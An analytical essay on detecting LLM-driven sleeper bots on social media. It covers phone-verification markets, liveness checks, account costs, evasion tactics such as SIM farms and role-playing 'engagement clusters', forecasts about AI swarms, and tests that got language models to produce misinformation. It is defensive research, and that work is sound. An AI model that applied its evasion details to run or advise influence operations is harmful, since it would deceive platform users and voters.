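Even if nothing in a sleeper bot's posts reveals that it is a bot, it needs an account, a phone number and a device to log in from, and the platform can check all three. Operators can pay to get past many of these checks, so how well the checks work depends a lot on the price.

### Signals that don't depend on writing

Most platforms confirm a new account by texting a code to a phone number, and some numbers are more likely to be accepted than others. Anton Dek, who studies the market for fake accounts, explains why in the University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms*. Companies sell virtual numbers to businesses by the thousand, but these often carry data that identifies the seller, and many platforms now block them. A number from an ordinary SIM card looks much more like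 a normal customer's. When Dek's team tried to verify fake American Facebook accounts, one large provider's numbers worked 21% of the time and another's over 90%, largely because of the difference between virtual and SIM card numbers.

Some platforms also ban a network address after a failed registration. Their apps can identify a device, which reveals when dozens of accounts share one phone. Login history helps detect bought accounts, because an account that has been sold usually starts logging in from a new device and perhaps a new country. The fox8 bots were probably bought accounts.

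Paying customers also give platforms their card details. Gurley and Allen (2026) interviewed people who had worked on platforms' safety teams for *Fraudulent Advertising and Account Integrity*, a report commissioned by the British regulator Ofcom. The interviewees said that payment information, behaviour and account characteristics are among the signals platforms use against fraudulent advertisers.

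Switching to a better language model changes none of this, because the operator's phone numbers, devices and connections stay the same. That may be why Reddit's filters stopped most of the Zurich accounts.

Operators can, however, rent more convincing phone numbers and connections. Commercial "SIM farms" hold thousands of SIM cards, receive verification codes and route traffic through mobile networks to disguise its origin. Smaller vendors resell existing accounts or build them up by hand. According to Dek, one SIM card can serve hundreds of platforms. Because each platform sees only its own records, it can't tell when a number has joined three hundred services in a month, which would look highly suspicious.

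According to Social Media Today, X's head of product, Nikita Bier, warned that if no human is "tapping on the screen", X will probably suspend the account and all associated accounts, even if the owner is only experimenting. Under this rule, X can suspend a sleeper without knowing its purpose. Suspending associated accounts may matter more, since X can use one exposed bot to find every other account that shares its phone or connection. Operators can prevent this by giving each bot its own phone and connection, but then they lose the savings from running bots in bulk.

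### What removal counts can show

In some years, Facebook removes more fake accounts than it has users. The yearly totals below come from PPC Land's *Facebook banned 3.5 billion fake accounts in 2025, VAB analysis finds* (2026). VAB, a trade body for video advertising that competes with Meta for advertisers, compiled them from Meta's own data.

| Year | Fake accounts removed from Facebook |
|---|---|
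| 2018 | 3.34 billion |
| 2019 | 6.50 billion |
| 2020 | 5.80 billion |
| 2021 | 6.50 billion |
| 2022 | 5.80 billion |
| 2023 | 2.62 billion |
| 2024 | 4.33 billion |
| 2025 | 3.50 billion |

The drop after 2022 could be good or bad news. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* leaves out sign-ups that Facebook blocks, so its count of deleted accounts can fall because enforcement has improved. Suppose operators attempt 1,000 registrations a year. In the first year, Facebook lets them all in and later deletes 900. In the second, it blocks 800 at sign-up and deletes 150 of the remaining 200. Deletions fall from 900 to 150, but the number of surviving fake accounts also falls, from 100 to 50.

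The number of accounts removed can also rise because attackers tried a crude method. Facebook removed 1.2 billion accounts in the last quarter of 2018 and 2.19 billion in the next. The company attributed the increase to attackers who used automation to create large numbers of accounts at once (Youn, 2019, *Facebook takes down more than 3 billion fake accounts in 6 months*). Later that year, Truthdig's *Facebook Says It Axed 3.2 Billion Fake Accounts in Last Six Months* reported that Facebook had caught nearly all of the 3.2 billion before they became active. The totals also include personal profiles that people made for their pets.

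Meta (2026) told a British parliamentary committee that it removed about 1.1 billion fake accounts from Facebook in the last quarter of 2025 and found 99.9% of them before any user reported them. That percentage covers only accounts that Meta removed, so it would be the same however many sleepers Facebook missed. In the purchase tests, where researchers knew which accounts were fake, Facebook removed 39% of them.

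In its evidence, Meta also describes six covert influence networks that it disrupted in the first half of 2026. Together they had about 1,450 Facebook accounts, roughly as many as Facebook removed every ten seconds in late 2025. Removal totals in the billions therefore give almost no indication of how well Meta finds carefully built personas.

Prevalence, the estimated share of active accounts that are fake, is more useful than the number of removals because it covers what remains after enforcement. Facebook put it at 5% of monthly users in 2019. Meta's *Report March 2026* (2026) puts it at about 4% of daily users in the third quarter of 2025 and 5% in the fourth, but these figures are rounded, so the rise could be small, such as from 4.4% to 4.6%. The 2019 estimate is close to the 2025 ones, although it uses monthly rather than daily users and the number of removals changed a great deal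 in between. Four percent of more than three billion monthly users would be about 120 million fake accounts, and Social Media Today notes that many people doubt the real figure is that low.

A steady prevalence fits the stalemate expected from the detect-then-evade cycle. But estimating prevalence depends on recognising fakes, and a good sleeper would pass as genuine, so the figure might not change even if LLM-driven sleepers were spreading. Comparisons over time may also get harder, because Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) says the company will start using AI tools to measure the prevalence of content that breaks its rules.

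### X's day of public updates

In July 2026 X removed 42,000 accounts that used chatbots to reply to people automatically. That number is unremarkable for X. Roboin's *X may continue its ban wave* (2026) reports that Bier said in April that X was suspending 208 bots a minute, a rate at which 42,000 suspensions take less than three and a half hours. Search Engine Journal's *X Live-Tweets Its Fight Against Chatbot Spam In Real-Time* collects the updates Bier posted around the July removal, which are more informative than the number because platforms rarely describe this work while it is going on.

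Most of the accounts had been posting generic commentary about AI to build an audience, and hoped AI companies would pay them for promotion. Other spammers had been generating replies with Grok, X's own chatbot, until X blocked that method the day before Bier mentioned it. One spammer, known for posts beginning "This guy is a great trader", had changed methods 40 times in six months, each time after X blocked the previous one. Bier said X now responds within 12 to 18 hours, whereas at Twitter such a problem would have lasted months.

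Forty changes in six months is about one every four or five days. If each method lasted 12 to 18 hours, the spammer had a working method for only 20 to 30 days out of roughly 180. That would be a good result for X, but it relies on Bier's own figure. It also assumes that the 12 to 18 hours begin when the spammer first uses the method, not when X notices it.

The case is also better evidence of adaptation than the academic datasets, because the same operator kept changing in response to a defence. It suggests that the delay between an evasion and a response can shrink from months to hours when a platform puts a team on it, whereas under the third of the five claims that delay should stay similar.

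That speed depends on visible spam, though, and a sleeper bot shows none until it activates. A network that activated a week before an election might lose most of its campaign, but one that activated the night before could finish before it was caught.

Bier also claimed that 99.99% of spam on X is economically motivated, a figure that was probably rhetorical rather than measured. A month later X announced the 200,000 suspected Chinese accounts that TechRadar reported. The July removal did not clear the site either. The News International's *X removes 42,000 AI chatbot accounts, wins praise from users* (2026) quotes someone who still saw so many automated replies that it felt as if millions of such accounts were left.

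### Asking for proof

Platforms increasingly ask account holders to prove that a person is present. They often use a liveness check, which *Explaining liveness detection* (Rijo, 2026) describes as a test of whether a face, finger or voice belongs to a living person at the sensor and not, for example, to a photograph. An attacker can try to fool the check by holding a picture or a screen up to the camera, or by feeding synthetic video into the software in place of the camera's image.

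Facebook and Instagram use video selfies mainly to confirm who owns an account. If Meta suspects that somebody has broken into an account, it may ask for a short video of the user's face. Meta's *How we are using facial recognition technology on images* describes how software turns the face into a set of numbers and compares it with the profile's photos. Matching usually takes a minute, according to Meta's *How are we using facial recognition technology to confirm your identity?*. Users who fail or decline the comparison may get a manual review or another way to confirm their identity.

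Such a comparison would have been hard for the Rome election bots to pass, because they used strangers' photographs. A bot that used a photograph of the operator's cousin would pass if the cousin agreed to help. *Google Now Asking For Users' Video Selfies to Verify Their Identities* (Landymore, 2026) reports that Google has also begun prompting users to record video selfies so they can get back into their accounts.

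X introduced a liveness check in October 2026 to counter bots. Hutchinson (2026), in *X adds liveness check to counter bots*, reports that suspected accounts must submit a selfie video or use Face ID or Touch ID, Apple's face and fingerprint locks. X also plans to accept a wave of the hand in front of the camera. Face ID and Touch ID protect privacy well because the phone sends the app only confirmation that the check succeeded, not the face or fingerprint data. As a result, X can't tell from the check whether one person has used the same thumb to verify fifty accounts.

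In July 2026 Meta launched a "Facebook Verified" badge for real people, which is also based on selfies. *Meta launches new Facebook Verified badge for actual, real humans* (Smith, 2026) describes it as a response to scammers who use generative AI. Readers can give less weight to accounts without a badge, so the badge could reduce a bot's influence even if nobody detects the bot. But a bot that obtained the badge would become more persuasive.

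None of these checks limits how many accounts a person can run, and personhood credentials are a proposed solution. An issuer would give an applicant a digital credential after confirming that they are a real person who doesn't already have one. The holder could then use cryptography to prove to a website that the credential is valid without revealing their name. If the website allowed only one account per credential, an operator who wanted 500 accounts would need credentials from 500 people.

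Checking that nobody applies twice requires something hard to duplicate, such as an iris. In January, Miller (2026) reported in *OpenAI's Biometric Social Network Aims to Distinguish Real Users from Bots* that OpenAI had fewer than ten people developing a humans-only social network, which might use Face ID or the iris-scanning Orb made by the identity company World.

| Check | What passing it shows | What remains possible |
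|---|---|---|
| Code sent by text | Somebody controls a phone number | Renting the number for a few minutes |
| Meta's video selfie | A face matches the profile's photos | A helper's face, or synthetic video of an invented one |
| X's selfie video | A living person seems to be present | One person passing for many accounts; synthetic video |
| Face ID or Touch ID | A phone's registered user is present | One person passing for many accounts |
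| Hand wave (planned) | Something like a moving hand is present | One person passing for many accounts; synthetic video |
| Personhood credential (proposed) | A person has used one of a limited number of tokens | Buying or borrowing tokens; several issuers per person |

These checks also don't show who writes the posts. A person can pass a video check and then go back to posting text from a language model.

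### Who gets challenged

X asks accounts to prove they are human only if its systems flag them for "unusual or automated-looking activity", according to the company's announcement, quoted in MediaPost's *X Asks Flagged Accounts To Prove Their Humanness* (2026). The new check therefore can't catch sleeper bots that X's detector misses.

Challenging flagged accounts can spare real users, though. In the earlier example of a million accounts, a detector flagged 9,000 bots and 9,900 people, a precision of 48%. Suppose the platform challenges these accounts instead of suspending them all, and 95% of the people pass but only half of the bots do. It then suspends 4,500 bots and 495 people, and precision rises to 90%. If operators learn to get nine in ten bots through, the platform suspends only 900 bots and the same 495 people, and precision falls to 65%.

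The 495 people would include some who can't complete the check and others who refuse, such as dissidents who don't want a company to have an image of their face. Mistakes on this scale are realistic. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) gives an average precision of about 91% for enforcement on Facebook, so roughly one action in eleven was wrong. This average covers many kinds of rules, and the rate for fake accounts may be quite different.

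### What a fake account costs

The best price data come from the Cambridge Online Trust and Safety Index, which Dek, Jon Roozenbeek and colleagues introduced in *Mapping the online manipulation economy* (2025). Each day, it tracks what vendors charge to receive a verification code, for more than 500 platforms and 197 countries. Over the year to July 2025, the average price was $0.08 for a Russian number, $0.10 for a British one and $0.26 for an American one. Numbers cost far more in Australia ($3.24) and Japan ($4.93), where SIM cards are expensive and buyers must show photo ID.

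| Platform | Average price of one verification |
|---|---|
| Meta | $0.08 |
| X, Instagram | $0.10 |
| TikTok, LinkedIn | $0.11 |
| Telegram | $0.89 |
| WhatsApp | $1.02 |

The Star's *Key barrier to online fraud can be bypassed for pennies, say researchers* (2025) quotes Roozenbeek calling the costs "absolutely trivial". The prices cover only the verification code, not a profile, a connection or any history, and some attempts fail. If a buyer had to pay for every failure, a $0.26 number that worked 21% of the time would cost an average of $1.24 per success.

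Prices also indicate when operators buy accounts. The Cambridge team found that prices rose by 12% on Telegram and 15% on WhatsApp in the 30 days before 61 national elections. Operators who buy accounts that late are not building sleepers. On Facebook and Instagram, prices had no link with elections. The researchers attribute this to the fact that buyers there can use accounts from any country, but the same pattern would also appear if buyers had stocked up long before.

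### A break-even example

An account is worth buying if it costs less than the total value of the posts it makes before removal. A 2022 study that Dek co-wrote found that about €10 bought 200 fake comments, or roughly five euro cents each. Suppose a comment seller pays $0.10 to verify each account and gets 20 comments from it before the platform removes it. Verification would then cost half a cent per comment. The 20 is an invented figure, and the calculation leaves out all other costs.

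| Situation | Cost per account | Comments per account | Cost per comment |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | $0.10 | 20 | 0.5 cents |
| Price doubles | $0.20 | 20 | 1 cent |
| Useful life halves | $0.10 | 10 | 1 cent |
| Both | $0.20 | 10 | 2 cents |

Doubling the price of an account has the same effect as halving how long it lasts, and the seller still makes a profit if both happen. To remove the profit by price alone, a platform would have to make accounts ten times as expensive, at $1 each, which is about what a WhatsApp verification already costs.

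The calculation is different for a sleeper because the operator has to keep the account running before it earns anything. Suppose the operator waits a year and spends $0.50 a month (again an invented figure) on each account's connection and language model. Suppose also that the platform removes accounts at the rate Boshmaf and colleagues saw on Facebook in 2011. An account then lasts a little over eight months on average, and the operator has to start about four for each one that survives the year. Including spending on the removed accounts, each survivor costs about $14.

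| Change | Accounts started per survivor | Cost per surviving sleeper |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | $14 |
| Verification price doubles | 4 | $14 (41 cents more) |
| Average life halves | 17 | $36 |

Doubling the price of a phone number hardly affects this operator. Halving the average account life raises this operator's costs far more than the comment seller's, because the risk of removal builds up over the whole wait. Accounts probably become safer as they age, which would make the sleeper cheaper than the table shows, but time would still be the operator's main expense.

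The timing of liveness checks matters for the same reason. If an operator could hire someone to pass a check for $1, one check at registration would raise the comment seller's cost per account from $0.10 to $1.10, and the business would lose money at 20 comments per account. One check when a sleeper account activates would raise its cost from $14 to $15. Monthly checks on every account would raise that cost to about $40, but every genuine user would also have to take a selfie each month.

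At five cents a comment, a $14 sleeper would have to post more than 270 comments to pay for itself. A government trying to influence an election doesn't have to recover its costs at market prices, and a thousand sleepers would cost it $14,000. So the fifth claim, that costs to operators stay low, holds easily for ordinary spam. A sleeper may cost over a hundred times as much as a phone verification and still be cheap for a state.

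### What platforms gain and lose

For Gurley and Allen, the realistic aim is to deter fraud by creating enough obstacles that it is no longer worth the effort. They also describe fraudsters testing one platform after another for the easiest target, so a strict platform may send them elsewhere. Their interviewees had heard executives argue that fraud damages users' trust and eventually makes them use a platform less. But platforms have to pay for identity checks before they see the benefit.

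Meta's advertising business shows how strong the short-term temptation to tolerate abuse can be. According to PPC Land's summary of a Reuters investigation, Meta projected in internal documents that about 10% of its 2024 revenue, some $16 billion, would come from advertisements for scams and banned goods. Meta reportedly banned an advertiser only when it was 95% certain of fraud. That threshold protects honest businesses, but it also lets fraudulent advertisers stay when Meta is only 90% certain.

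Removing a sleeper bot costs Meta no advertising income directly, because the bot pays nothing. Meta (2026) reported revenue of $60.8 billion for the second quarter of 2026, of which $59.36 billion came from advertising, according to PPC Land's *Meta profit drops 8% to $15.8bn as legal charges hit ad gains* (2026). But advertisers pay to reach people, and Meta's count of daily users across its apps had grown by only 3% in a year. If fake accounts make up 4% or 5% of Facebook's daily users, removing them all at once could turn a year of growth on Facebook into a decline. Advertisers also have good reason to object to paying to reach bots.

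X has created part of its own problem by paying users whose posts attract engagement. *X updates its engagement bait detection* (Hutchinson, 2026) reports that X now removes users from the scheme if they ask for engagement three or more times, and that it found 1.5 million stolen posts in a single payment cycle. X uses Grok to catch people gaming the scheme, and spammers have used Grok to write their replies.

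X also lets businesses run chatbot accounts, which Hutchinson thinks may have made the bot problem worse. Bier objects to AI that engages with users without a human in the loop, but a business chatbot presumably does that too. Such accounts deceive nobody if they are clearly labelled, but allowing them means X can no longer suspend an account just because no human is tapping on the screen. It has to distinguish permitted business chatbots from banned automation.

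Outsiders have few ways to check how platforms handle these conflicts. According to VAB, Meta has not included an estimate of false and duplicate accounts in its filings to the US securities regulator since 2023. It has also stopped reporting Facebook's monthly users, so outsiders can no longer calculate how many accounts it removes for each one it keeps.

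## Earlier forecasts and how they turned out

Outsiders can rarely measure fake accounts directly, but they can check forecasts that experts based on the history of detection. Several made since 2020 are now old enough to judge. Most were right about what bots would be able to do but less reliable about the consequences.

### Cresci's forecast of 2020

In *A Decade of Social Bot Detection*, Cresci predicted that the most sophisticated bots and trolls would become indistinguishable from one another, and probably from legitimate users too. He expected this partly because people and older classifiers had missed most of the social spambots. He also pointed to the language models GPT-2 and GPT-3 and to software that generates photographs of people who don't exist. He therefore wanted detectors to measure how closely accounts coordinate, and researchers to test those detectors on simulated bots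 before similar real ones appeared.

His first prediction came true for anyone who judges an account by its writing. Text alone was almost useless for finding the bots in BotSim-24. The prediction was less accurate for platforms, which see more than an account's writing. Reddit's filters stopped most of the Zurich accounts.

The success of this forecast is weak evidence that the history of spambot detection predicts its future. The old datasets don't clearly show each wave of bots improving on the last. Language models were also developed for reasons unrelated to bot detection, so Cresci would probably have been right about text even if no operator had ever adapted to a detector.

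His advice about coordination has proved partly right. Group signals distinguished the fox8 bots better than Botometer or text detectors did. But no coordination detector produced the leads that exposed fox8 and Meliorator.

For the simulated bots, Cresci suggested training two neural networks against each other, one to produce fake accounts and one to recognise them. He hoped that the second would become a better detector. The EvoBot experiment later used a similar design, but retraining recovered only part of the performance the detector had lost, and the detector still worked poorly on other datasets.

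### Ferrara's forecast of 2023

Ferrara published his survey of bot detection in June 2023, about six months after ChatGPT's release. He reasoned from studies of 2019 models, which found that even expert readers had trouble recognising text from GPT-2. Text from later models was presumably even closer to human writing. He expected detectors that rely on wording to struggle, and recommended adding signals from accounts' networks and behaviour, if possible across several platforms.

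The fox8 study soon bore out Ferrara's first point, because text classifiers could not reliably tell the bots from real users. Ferrara's other main idea was to get training data from "generative agents", simulated characters that remember their experiences and use them to plan. BotSim-24 later provided such data, but it had a flaw that detectors could exploit, so having many labelled examples does not guarantee that they are useful.

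Ferrara hedged most of his predictions and closed with seven research directions, so few outcomes could have proved him wrong. One direction that bears directly on sleeper bots was to develop methods that follow an account's behaviour over time, since many detectors take only a single snapshot. Researchers have still not tested such a method on LLM-driven accounts that switch from small talk to politics after several months.

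### The warning about the 2024 election

Doshi and colleagues made a bolder prediction in 2024, that bots would "continue to cause political chaos and confusion" and that others could deploy sleeper social bots as early as that year's US election. They had built their own bots in six months, with two talented programmers and very little money. Because the software was widely available, they thought such bots were probably already online.

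The earlier forecasts were right that LLM-driven political bots were in use. Clemson researchers exposed a network of them posting replies on X. But the network's posts drew very few likes or reposts, so its effect fell far short of chaos.

The most authoritative assessment of foreign activity in the 2024 US election is classified, but *No evidence of successful foreign meddling in 2024 election, spy agencies found* (Matishak, 2026) describes it, citing anonymous sources. US intelligence agencies completed the assessment in 2025 and found no evidence that a foreign adversary had successfully interfered. Russia, Iran and China had all run influence campaigns, and Russia's, which supported Donald Trump, was the most significant.

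This finding covers only foreign adversaries, so it would miss a domestic bot network. In their public reports on earlier elections, the agencies used "interference" for attacks on the voting process and "influence" for attempts to sway voters. If the classified report uses the words the same way, the finding doesn't settle whether propaganda changed anyone's mind.

Three claims about 2024 are distinct, though people often treat them as one: that investigators found few AI-driven operations, that few existed, and that they had little effect. The Clemson network's low engagement supports the claim of little effect, but only for operations that somebody found. None of this evidence establishes that few operations existed, because the number found also depends on the share that investigators detect. If 20 networks are active in each of two elections, and investigators find half of them the first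 time and a quarter the second time, the number found drops from ten to five.

### The 2026 midterms

Investigators may well have found a smaller share in 2026. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Are the U.S. Midterms Vulnerable to Foreign Meddling?*, the Trump administration had scaled back federal work against foreign disinformation. DiMolfetta (2026), in *Officials see gaps in election communications as AI makes foreign influence easier*, describes weaker cooperation among the federal government, the states and industry. Threat reports from technology firms and independent monitors showed some foreign tactics, as Tisler (2026) notes in *AI Is Changing Foreign Election Influence*, but firms choose which cases to publish.

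Drozdiak (2026), in *Russia, China and Iran Harness AI for US Midterm Disinformation*, reported that all three countries had used tools such as ChatGPT and Claude to plan propaganda. Officials feared that the countries would use the same methods on the midterms, but less than three weeks before the vote, officials still did not know whether they were doing so.

On 20 October, the day after early voting began in Texas, a video appeared that falsely accused the Senate candidate James Talarico of misconduct. It was probably AI-generated and had links to Russia. Google's and Microsoft's AI tools then repeated its claims, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility*. This operation did not need sleeper accounts, and an operator who can get a false story into a chatbot's answers has less need for large numbers of believable personas.

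Political advertisers also used AI, often without disclosing it. Xinhua's *How AI muddies the waters ahead of U.S. midterm elections?* (2026) cites a Wesleyan Media Project count of 220 AI-generated advertisements worth more than $137 million, compared with $50,000 worth in the 2024 cycle.

According to a post-election analysis by CNA (2026), a Singaporean news broadcaster, neither these advertisements nor foreign operations appear to have changed the results. The experts it consulted thought the real harm might be deeper division and lost trust, which are much harder to measure.

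*After the Vote*, by the monitoring group Open Measures, describes thousands of accounts boosting reports of polling problems on Election Day and speculating that the problems were deliberate. The fraud rumours shrank after Trump told reporters he was willing to accept the results. The timing suggests that his statement affected the rumours more than the number of accounts did, whoever ran them.

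It is still early to judge these elections. The intelligence report on 2024 was not finished until the following year, and a sleeper network that investigators missed in November could be discovered much later.

### The argument that swarms are different

Schroeder and colleagues posted their paper on "malicious AI swarms" in May 2025, and *Science* published it in January 2026. They define a swarm as a set of AI agents that keep their own identities and memories, share goals while varying what they write, and adapt to people's responses with little human supervision. They predict that future operations will overcome the limits of earlier ones.

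They think five advances matter:

- One operator can coordinate thousands of personas in real time and leave local decisions to the agents.
- Agents can map social networks and choose which communities to infiltrate.
- They can imitate people well enough to evade detectors that look for copied text or synchronised posting.
- They can test variants of a message and spread the most successful ones.
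- They can stay in a community for a long time and gradually change how it talks.

The last of these is closest to the sleeper bot, although such a swarm would push its message slowly instead of waiting for a signal.

Schroeder and colleagues' claim about testing is the easiest to check against a real operation. They write that, given enough feedback, swarms may run millions of small experiments. The Clemson network posted about 130,000 replies and drew about one like or repost for every 23 replies. If each reply got 50 views, the network had 6.5 million views in total and one like or repost for every 1,150 views. To confirm by the usual statistical standards that one message draws 20% more reactions than another, an operator would need about 500,000 views of each, so the network had enough views for six such tests. Detecting a message that worked twice as well would have taken about 27,000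 views of each version, enough for around 120 tests.

An operator could learn much faster by having a large following or by first testing messages on simulated readers. But adding accounts that hardly anyone reads would provide little feedback.

Schroeder and colleagues recommend that platforms monitor constantly for unusual coordination and let outsiders audit the results. Users could turn on "AI shields" that label or hide posts likely to come from a swarm. An international "AI Influence Observatory" would collect evidence and publish verified reports. They also suggest stronger proof of where accounts come from, reputations that carry over between services, and small subscription fees, while letting verified people post anonymously.

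They expect attackers to respond by imitating grassroots movements, and warn that swarms could file false reports to turn the shields against real users. In this respect, they forecast the same cycle of detection and evasion, with faster and more varied bots.

### The NATO centre's report

Bergmanis-Korāts and Chia are more certain that the danger is already here. Their April 2026 report for the NATO centre in Riga describes a system with separate agents for finding vulnerable communities, inventing personas, writing posts, publishing them and measuring the response.

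Its most distinctive mechanism is the "engagement cluster", in which bots play different parts in the same conversation. In an example about heart medication, one bot poses as a concerned doctor, another poses as an anxious patient, and a third recommends alternatives. Another plays a sceptic who raises reasonable-sounding questions for the others to answer, and another plays a former sceptic who describes being persuaded.

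Such a cluster might evade group detectors that look for similar posts, because its members appear to disagree. The campaigning agents in Orlando and colleagues' simulation stood out partly because they all wrote much the same thing. But the bots in a cluster still have to post in the same conversation. In the example, the supporting personas join over 45 minutes, which leaves a pattern of timing and replies that a platform could find.

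The report offers little evidence for its stronger claims. Its researchers tried to make eight language models produce misinformation, and their success rate ranged from 5.75% of requests for Claude 4 Sonnet to 80% for an open model without its safety training. These tests didn't measure whether platforms would catch the accounts posting the material. Bergmanis-Korāts and Chia also say that platforms' defences failed to stop their seven-day campaign, but they don't explain how they tested this, and the campaign may have been simulated.

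Like Cresci six years earlier, they recommend looking for coordination instead of judging posts individually. They would also add friction to mass engagement, require more proof of identity in high-risk settings, and teach people to recognise manipulation before they encounter it. More controversially, they want Western governments to build offensive systems, using open models with the safety constraints removed. Schroeder and colleagues, by contrast, think that even openly labelled counter-messaging by defensive AI is perhaps the most dangerous of their own proposals.

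### Whether any of this persuades people

Sceptics can point to Russia's 2016 operation on Twitter, which had no detectable effect on opinions or turnout. Doshi and colleagues acknowledge similar doubts in a footnote. Exposure to the Russian posts was concentrated among users who already identified strongly as Republicans, and people saw far more posts from American politicians and news media. Better writing would not have broadened that audience or made the Russian posts a larger share of what people saw.

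Schroeder and colleagues reply that human staff made the 2016 operation slow and expensive, and that language models have changed firmly held beliefs in the laboratory. The Zurich experiment gives the second point some support outside the laboratory, because its comments changed people's minds at least three times as often as human users' comments did. But people post on that forum to hear counterarguments. Elsewhere an operator has to get people's attention first, and the Rybar tweets suggest that this depends heavily on an account's follower count.

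Another reply to the sceptics is that persuasion is the wrong thing to measure, because a false story can take up people's attention even if they don't believe it. *Researchers Say Propaganda Doesn't Have to Persuade to Work* (Jackson and Hendrix, 2026) introduces new work from Clemson on a Russian campaign known as Storm-1516. The researchers followed the campaign's fabricated stories about Ukraine's president through social media and into Google searches.

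These two aims require different bots. An operator who wants attention needs a burst of activity, which platforms have a fair chance of noticing. Sleeper bots are better suited to slow persuasion, but there is little evidence that it works on people who haven't agreed to a discussion.

### What happened with email spam

Email shows that defenders can do well even when they can't keep up with changes in the text. Xinhua quotes Frances Haugen, a former Facebook data engineer, as saying that people spreading disinformation can keep tweaking a post until some versions get past moderation. Email spammers did much the same with misspellings, images and random words. In January 2004 Bill Gates predicted that spam would be solved within two years. He was too optimistic, and one of the remedies he favoured, charging senders, never caught on. Spam still makes up a large share of email, but most of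 it never reaches an inbox.

Mail providers achieved this largely by judging senders as well as messages. A standard called SPF lets the owner of a domain, such as a company's web address, list the servers that may send its mail. Another, DKIM, adds a cryptographic signature to each message. A third, DMARC, lets the owner specify what receiving providers should do with messages that fail these checks.

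A spammer can pass all three authentication checks by registering a new domain, so authentication alone doesn't reveal spam. But it lets mail providers track a sender's reputation, so complaints about one message count against that sender's later messages, even if the wording is completely different. Since 2024, Google and Yahoo have required bulk senders to authenticate their mail and keep their complaint rates below 0.3%.

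Social networks share some of the conditions that made this work.

| Condition | Email | Social networks |
|---|---|---|
| Signals besides text | Sending server and domain | Phone number, device and connection |
| Mild penalties | Spam folder | Reduced reach |
| User complaints | Common for bulk spam | Rare for friendly small talk |
| Senders' reputations | Businesses protect established domains | New users have little reputation to lose |
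| Shared records | Many providers use the same blocklists | Platforms mostly rely on their own data |
| Defender's incentives | Unwanted mail only adds costs | Bots can raise user and engagement figures |

Platforms have one clear advantage over mail providers because they see everything an account does on their service and decide how widely its posts spread. They could limit new accounts' reach until they earned a good reputation, which would make spambots less profitable without requiring the platform to identify each one.

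Sleepers are harder to stop this way because they have time to earn a reputation. Bulk email senders similarly "warm up" a new domain with small amounts of harmless mail, and some services automate this by having mailboxes open and answer one another's messages. The Malaysian bot platform that Anthropic described had "warm-up logic" for the same purpose.

Email defences are also much weaker against patient, small-scale fraud. A criminal who takes over an employee's account can study the company's correspondence and then ask a colleague to make a payment. The message passes authentication and benefits from the real employee's reputation. In 2023, Americans reported to the FBI about $2.9 billion in losses from this and similar business email scams. The success against bulk spam therefore gives much more reason for optimism about mass-produced bots than about a few hundred carefully maintained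 sleepers.
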